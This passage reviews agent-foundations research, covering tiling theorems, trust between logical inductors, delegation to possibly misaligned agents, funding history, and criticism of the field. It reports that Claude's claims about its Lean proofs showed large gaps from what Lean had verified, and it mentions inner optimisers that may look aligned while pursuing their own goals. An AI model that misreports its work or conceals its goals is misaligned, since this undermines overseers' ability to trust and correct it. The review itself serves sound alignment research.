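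The proof adds one step at a time. By the market's estimate, today's action is at least as good as $b_t$, because the agent chose the action with the higher estimate. For the next step, the proof uses the fact that a logical inductor's expectation of a quantity today agrees, in the limit, with what it expects today that its expectation will be tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent will again choose the action with the higher estimate, so today it expects that choice to be at least as good as $b_{t+1}$.

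This argument works only if the agent expects as much from "whatever I do" as from the specific action it will take. The two expectations must be equal in the limit, even if someone had changed up to $c$ of the agent's recent actions. This condition resembles Faith in Joint Argmax, and it can fail when the environment simulates the agent and punishes whichever action the agent takes. The agent then expects a utility of 0 from its own choice but 1/2 from either particular action, because it can't predict which one it will take. This gives it a reason to let almost any other program choose for it.

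The restriction to a fixed number of steps is also hard to remove. If the past $c$ actions could have gone differently, the equality must hold for $2^c$ possible pasts, which is more than a million for twenty steps. It may take a different amount of time to become accurate for each one. If the agent extends its trust over more steps as time goes on, new pasts may be added faster than the equality becomes accurate for the old ones. Small doubts about each step also compound. A swimmer who is 99% sure at each minute that she will continue for another minute has about a 37% chance of still swimming after 100 minutes, so she might reasonably stay on shore even if an island would be worth reaching.

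The theorem also falls well short of showing that an agent can trust an equally capable reasoner. $B$ can't respond to the agent's prices, and if $B$ examined the environment, the agent might be unable to work out $B$'s actions in time. The agent trusts itself over another program only if it can simulate that program. Since $U$ depends only on actions, no predictor can respond to the agent's policy. The agent learns to take the 10 in the five-and-ten problem and to refuse to pay in XOR blackmail, but it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So Eisenstat's result doesn't cover the cases that motivated updateless decision theory.

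### Replacing omniscience with repeated trials

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed manuscript, tries to weaken the assumptions of Theorem 3 by letting the agent learn from experience. It first allows Faith in Joint Argmax to fail by some amount $\varepsilon$. The rest of the proof does not increase this error, so a self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary one by at most $\varepsilon$.

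The manuscript then shrinks this error by using a BRIA, the agent that tests hypotheses that each recommend an option and promise a reward. Each pair of choices has a hypothesis that recommends it and promises slightly less than the pair's true average reward. Over many rounds, the BRIA has to earn about as much as the best pair offers, so the average error goes to zero. Similar arguments deal with the agent's errors about Action Coordination and about its own decision procedure.

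These arguments need new conditions. One version requires that the agent's choice in one situation provide no information about its choice in the other, and that one action be best whatever the other choice is. The button game fails the second condition because green is best only if the other press is green. A weaker version drops the independence requirement but still requires the agent's actual choice to be best against every alternative in the other situation.

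Another version removes these conditions by committing the agent to explore. The agent must try every pair of choices infinitely often, but in a shrinking fraction of rounds. An agent that played the button game this way would eventually learn that pressing green twice pays 10 dollars. However, it needs to play many times, and the average reward for each pair has to stay the same. Garrabrant's example with a market that predicts the agent violates the second requirement, because the payoff for an action there depends on how often the agent takes it. The agent also selects both choices together, which brings this version closer to UDT 1.1 and further from the original goal of trusting a later self to make its own choices.

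The conclusion is also weaker, because the agent's preference for self-modification vanishes only on average over the rounds. The agent could strongly prefer to modify itself in every round whose number is a perfect square, which is a thousand of the first million rounds, and the average would still go to zero. If the modification were permanent, one such round would be enough to affect every later round.

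### When to let someone else decide

Demski has since turned from an agent's trust in itself to trust between different reasoners. According to MATS, a research programme that pairs fellows with mentors, he now plans to give less priority to perfecting decision theory and to study agents that update in the usual way. He represents humanity's scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI's progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

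This requires a definition of trust that doesn't assume the two agree. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) provides one. It begins with the usual principle, called Reflection, that you should adopt an expert's probabilities as your own once you learn them. This principle fails if the expert is *modest*, meaning unsure what its own probabilities are or whether they are right.

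In their example, there are two possible worlds, $a$ and $b$. In world $a$ the expert is 70% confident of being in $a$, and in world $b$ it is 40% confident of being in $a$. If you learn that the expert's confidence is 70%, you should be certain that you are in $a$, rather than 70% confident. This violates Reflection, although the expert's opinion is clearly useful.

A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what its own opinions were. This rule is too permissive. Suppose the expert is 20% confident of $a$ in world $a$ and 80% confident of $a$ in world $b$. Once told its own opinions, it would know which world it was in and would agree with you. But if it had to bet without being told, it would always bet on the wrong world.

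Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert make any decision for you, using its opinions and your goals. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Let $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ be your expectation and $\mathbb{E}$ the expert's. For every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[X\mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t\bigr]\ \ge\ t.$$

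If all you learn is that the expert expects at least $t$, you should expect at least $t$ too. If you think $a$ and $b$ are equally likely, you can totally trust the first expert, whose bets on which world is actual always win. The second expert fails this test, because if you learned that it was at least 80% confident of $a$, you would know that you were in $b$.

Total Trust assumes that the expert shares your goals. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider an expert that might not. They prove that, under some conditions on the available choices, you should let an agent make every possible decision only if learning its beliefs and goals would bring your preferences into line with its own, a standard few agents would meet.

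Trust over a limited range of decisions requires much less. In their example, you give rain a probability of 50%, while the agent's probability is either 60% or 40%. You believe the agent is too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if the agent's probability is 60% and certainly be sunny if it is 40%. Someone will offer a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price you don't yet know. If the price is 50 cents, you expect to gain nothing by deciding for yourself. You expect to gain 25 cents on average by letting the agent decide, because it buys only when it is going to rain. At prices below 40 cents or above 60, the agent makes the same choice you would.

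You should therefore delegate whatever the ticket costs, even though you would sometimes disagree with the agent after learning its opinion. For example, if the ticket costs 90 cents and you learn that the agent's probability is 60%, you would want to buy, but the agent would refuse.

Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent may face different decisions than you would. Even if you would trust it with any given decision, delegating to it might be a mistake if its abilities led it into worse situations.

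### Two inductors and machine-checked proofs

In 2026, Demski and Anson Berns began adapting Dorst and colleagues' results to logical inductors. One inductor represents human inquiry and another represents AI, and Total Trust provides an abstract criterion for when the first should rely on the second. They then ask whether particular ways of constructing the AI's inductor would meet that criterion. Berns concentrates on negative results and Demski on positive ones. Demski also hopes to model how people should give an AI feedback on moral questions when they are unsure of the answers.

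They did most of the mathematics with Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, and occasionally asked OpenAI's GPT 5.5 for a second opinion. Demski asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When he described the project after about two months, he had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. He read the ordinary mathematical explanations as he would read a paper, and questioned Claude about whether the Lean code proved the same results.

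Several times, this questioning exposed large gaps between what Claude had claimed and what Lean had verified, and Demski expected to find more. Lean rejects an invalid argument, but it accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement, or a proof that depends on an assumption someone added to make it work. It also can't check whether the explanation expresses what the researchers meant, or whether what they meant is a reasonable model of the world. An elaborate mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought the problem through, but Demski warns that this no longer holds when a language model can produce one on request.

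Demski was not confident that the method was faster than ordinary research, but he felt that Claude had become good enough for him to keep making progress. He and Berns released their notes, conversations with the models and recordings of their meetings so that others could join in. Demski planned to work through the results himself and publish a version written by hand. Until someone compares the formal statements with the claims, the released material is more reliable as a record of the pair's goals than of their results.

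Demski also noted that the model ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. An AI that predicts a bank run may cause one, for example, and its prediction would then count as accurate. Demski added that the model addresses only "outer alignment", the problem of choosing the right target for an AI system's training, and not whether the trained system will pursue that target.

It also leaves out updateless reasoning and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent that takes both boxes has a reason to rewrite itself before a predictor examines it. By this criterion, people could therefore have good reason to trust an AI that doesn't trust its later self.

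## Who does this work, and the argument over whether it matters

For years, MIRI paid for much of this research, including logical induction and part of Kosoy's work. It began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 (MIRI, 2024, end-of-year update), and in 2023 it turned to informing policymakers and the public about the dangers of AI. At the end of June 2024, it parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which included Garrabrant and Demski. According to MIRI's newsletter, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered keeping the team as an independent group under its legal umbrella but decided against it.

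Some people who valued the research welcomed the split. One commenter on the newsletter had drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the team, however, the commenter concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own aims than working for an organisation that had lost hope in them.

### Small groups and short grants

Demski had no job for at least several weeks. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), he reported that he had not yet secured a grant and invited readers to support him through monthly donations. He wrote that highly secretive work at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out, and that secrecy slows research by cutting it off from feedback, so he planned to work more in public.

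From January to April 2025, Demski mentored volunteers through AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme that asked for ten hours a week, and received no funding for it. In his call for applicants, *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he wrote that he knew of nobody else still working on tiling. MATS has since listed him as a research scientist at AFFINE and as the mentor of a stream on trust between reasoners. Newcomers mostly seem to enter the field through programmes like these. The first infra-Bayesian agent, for example, came out of a SPAR project.

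Kosoy and Appel make up the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Kosoy had a career in software before she began this research in her free time. MIRI later began paying her, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* grant report lists $100,000 for her work. Kosoy's undated appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, put the past year's spending at about $400,000. The money came from MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds. The appeal sought money for a third researcher for about a year. Manifund lists it as "Not funded", with nothing raised.

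The 400,000 dollars may not reflect what CORAL has now. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Kosoy's project as closed, and ARIA has redirected the wider programme towards a toolkit for mathematical assurance and its use in cybersecurity.

A newer group, AIXI Labs, studies idealised agents based on AIXI and hopes to apply the lessons to agents built on language models. An undated job advertisement on AcademicJobsOnline lists the core team as founder Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. Its funders include the Alignment Project of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

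Everyone working in this field would fit in a lecture room. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for Agent Foundations 2026, a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. They planned for about 35 people, and the topics included logical induction, learning theory and decision theory.

### Why a theory might have to give up both assumptions

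The argument for the work is that an agent inside its world cannot know every logical consequence of its beliefs or be sure that its hypotheses include the true world. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that it must reason differently from a standard Bayesian agent. They feel that AIXI lets them understand how Alexei, the video game player, works, and they want to understand Emmy, the agent inside its world, equally well.

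Real agents clearly lack both properties, but a theory of them may not need to leave both out, since physicists learn a lot from models without friction. Wyeth provisionally holds that AIXI, which assumes both, is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

The best reply is that some problems disappear once you make these assumptions. Demski points out in *Seeking Collaborators* that it is easy to trust someone if you can foresee everything they will do. A theory in which agents can compute each other's actions therefore can't explain how to trust a reasoner more capable than yourself. Similarly, an agent whose hypotheses always include the truth never has to decide what to do when all of them are wrong. AIXI may still be a good model for other questions, such as whether a powerful agent would tamper with its own reward.

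Even if this reply is right, a theory could give up both assumptions and still be of little use. The results so far also cover the four problems of embedded agency unevenly:

| Line of work | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction and optimal estimators | World-models: uncertainty about computations | Modelling one world at several levels of detail |
| Bounded rational inductive agents | Decision theory: choosing without estimating the rewards of options not taken | Updateless choice |
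| Infra-Bayesianism | World-models without a true hypothesis; decisions when others predict the agent | Uncertainty about computations, which Kosoy handles with metalaws |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | World-models: finding oneself in the world, and goals that survive a change of physics | How such an agent learns |
| Tiling theorems | Robust delegation: trusting a later self or another reasoner | Learning someone else's goals and accepting correction |

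Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation is an attempt to have a system learn someone else's goals, but it is still informal.

None of these lines of work solves subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. The work on the hyena problem, in which one bidder inside an agent spoils another's plan, probably comes closest. Demski and Garrabrant warn that any search through a rich enough set of possibilities may find an optimiser with its own goals and a reason to look aligned. Developers train neural networks by this kind of search, so subsystem alignment is the problem closest to how people build AI systems today, but the theorems have the least to offer on it.

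### Two ideas of what the theory is for

Kosoy wants a mathematical definition of an aligned agent and algorithms that provably satisfy it. In an undated interview with Will Petillo, she said that the proofs could rest on unproved conjectures with strong evidence behind them, as they do in cryptography. She described three ways the theory could affect real systems:

- Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, and combine it with the theory of agents to draw conclusions about those systems.
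- They might design new learning algorithms that they understand well enough to replace deep learning.
- They might prove that a simple algorithm is safe and design a practical one by analogy. Deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of actions, already stands in this relation to an older method with a mathematical theory.

Demski, by contrast, starts with the arguments people give for trusting a system. His MATS page says that a safety technique is only as good as its safety argument, and that the best arguments on both sides of the AI risk debate are still highly informal. He wants to replace them with formal arguments whose assumptions everyone can see, beginning with simplified cases. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, he hoped researchers could come to some agreement on safety criteria and designs, which might then reach commercial AI, perhaps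 through regulation.

A guarantee about an algorithm is useful only if somebody runs that algorithm or something close enough to it. A model of trust could help people who never run a logical inductor, but only if real people and AI systems resemble the model in the relevant ways. Demski conceded in *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers could fully solve tiling under logical uncertainty without learning much about when people can trust AI. He expected the tiling work to deal mainly with trust between AI systems whose values are fixed, and hoped to move on to systems that help people who are unsure of their own values.

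### Guarantees that arrive too late

Many of the theorems describe only what happens in the limit. When a commenter suggested proving what a learning system converges to, Demski himself objected that "convergence time will be too long for interesting learning systems".

Kosoy agrees that guarantees in the limit are not enough, and told Petillo that a theory should establish how much data an agent needs to learn particular facts. Her regret bounds with Appel move toward this because they hold after any number of rounds, but even for small problems they become useful only after very many episodes.

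AIXI Labs objects to a different requirement, that an algorithm should run efficiently even in the worst case. It argues in its announcement that AI has always made progress by using learned heuristics on problems that are intractable in the worst case. On this view, researchers who insist on efficient algorithms with proofs would essentially have to replace deep learning.

Kosoy draws a different conclusion from the same fact. She told Petillo that for arbitrary data, no efficient algorithm can find the right model, even if a neural network could represent it perfectly. Since neural networks learn so many different things in practice, the real world must have some special structure that helps them. The world might consist of parts that one can largely understand separately, for instance. Kosoy wants to describe that structure mathematically and then prove guarantees only for worlds that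 have it. She calls the goal a *frugal universal prior*, one broad enough to describe many kinds of phenomena but restricted enough for an efficient algorithm to learn from. Such a prior would answer the objection, but nobody has found one. In its work on *compositional learning theory*, CORAL is trying to explain how learners exploit this kind of structure.

### Algorithms nobody can use

The known logical induction algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is inefficient too. The first infra-Bayesian agent runs, but only on tiny problems. Demski and Garrabrant answer that a theory can explain something without being practical, as AIXI does for Alexei, their example of an agent separate from its environment.

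That is a reasonable defence of Demski's project, which uses logical inductors as models of inquiry. It is a weaker defence of Kosoy's, because a proof that an impractical algorithm is safe doesn't apply to the faster one somebody builds instead. Her three routes are ways of closing this gap, and each depends on research still at an early stage.

AIXI Labs accepts the gap between theory and practice. It intends to prove safety properties for ideal agents that no computer can run, build practical versions from language models, and test whether those versions still have the properties. Researchers can then use the proofs to decide what to test, and confidence in the practical versions has to come from the tests.

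### Systems built without the theory

Engineers built today's AI systems mostly by trial and error. A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement argued that the theory also addresses the wrong problem. AIXI's goal is to maximise reward, but developers use reward to shape a model's behaviour. They first train the model on a large body of data, then reward it in short episodes that are relatively easy to judge. The commenter saw little reason to expect systems trained this way to become more like AIXI as they improve.

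The same criticism applies to results about regret, including Appel and Kosoy's, since regret measures lost reward. It applies less to infra-Bayesian physicalism, where the agent's goals concern which programs run, and hardly at all to the tiling theorems, which allow any utility function.

Kosoy's case for theory doesn't require current systems to resemble her agents. She told Petillo that measurements of existing systems can't reliably predict what later ones will do, because a trend may hold for years and then break, or developers may switch to different algorithms. In her view, the leading companies adjust a system whenever it misbehaves until the problem goes away, which will work until they face a problem they notice too late or can't fix. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study them before anyone builds them.

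Others outside this field also think experiments won't be enough. In June 2026, Clark reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus had founded a nonprofit called Sequent. They argue that AI companies' experimental work is unlikely to provide confidence in a superintelligent system before it is trained. This supports having *some* theory, but a theory of neural networks might meet that need better than a theory of ideal agents. Kosoy would like experiments and theory to guide each other, but acknowledged to Petillo that her own research had much less contact with experiments than some theoretical work on neural networks.

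Another commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* questioned how much the theory of self-modification matters. The commenter argued that developers could keep a system's learning algorithm fixed and let the system become powerful in other ways, which might make good behaviour easier to prove. Demski replied that if nobody knows what algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views on self-improvement. That is a good reason for caution, but it raises the problem of subsystem alignment again, where the theory has least to offer.

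### Too little time

Soares and Yudkowsky object that the results won't come soon enough. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged it very unlikely that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and made an international halt to developing smarter-than-human AI its main policy goal. Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all with their current cognitive ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

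One of Kosoy's two answers to Petillo was that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably still several decades away. This now looks like the weaker answer. Sequent's founders think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. Wyeth has become increasingly convinced that little time may be left, partly because his earlier view of the limits of language models led to poor predictions. He is moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations towards more direct safety research.

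Her other answer is that if governments do delay dangerous AI, someone has to use the extra time, and she thinks theoretical foundations are the most important thing to work on during it. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast. A commenter on MIRI's newsletter made the same point, asking why an organisation that wants a pause would stop sponsoring the research the pause is for. A MIRI staff member, who personally considered agent foundations a net good, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research but that its leaders weren't hopeful enough about this kind to keep supporting it. So the disagreement is also about how promising this theory is, and more time alone wouldn't settle that.

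AI systems might also speed up the research, though Demski, who uses them for his proofs, is not sure they have done so yet. The commenter who drafted the open letter wanted the field to be ready for a period when they do. But Demski wrote in 2024 that new tiling theorems need new ideas, and that finding those ideas takes philosophical skill as well as mathematics. If AI makes proofs easier to produce, progress will depend more on the few people who can judge which theorems are worth proving.
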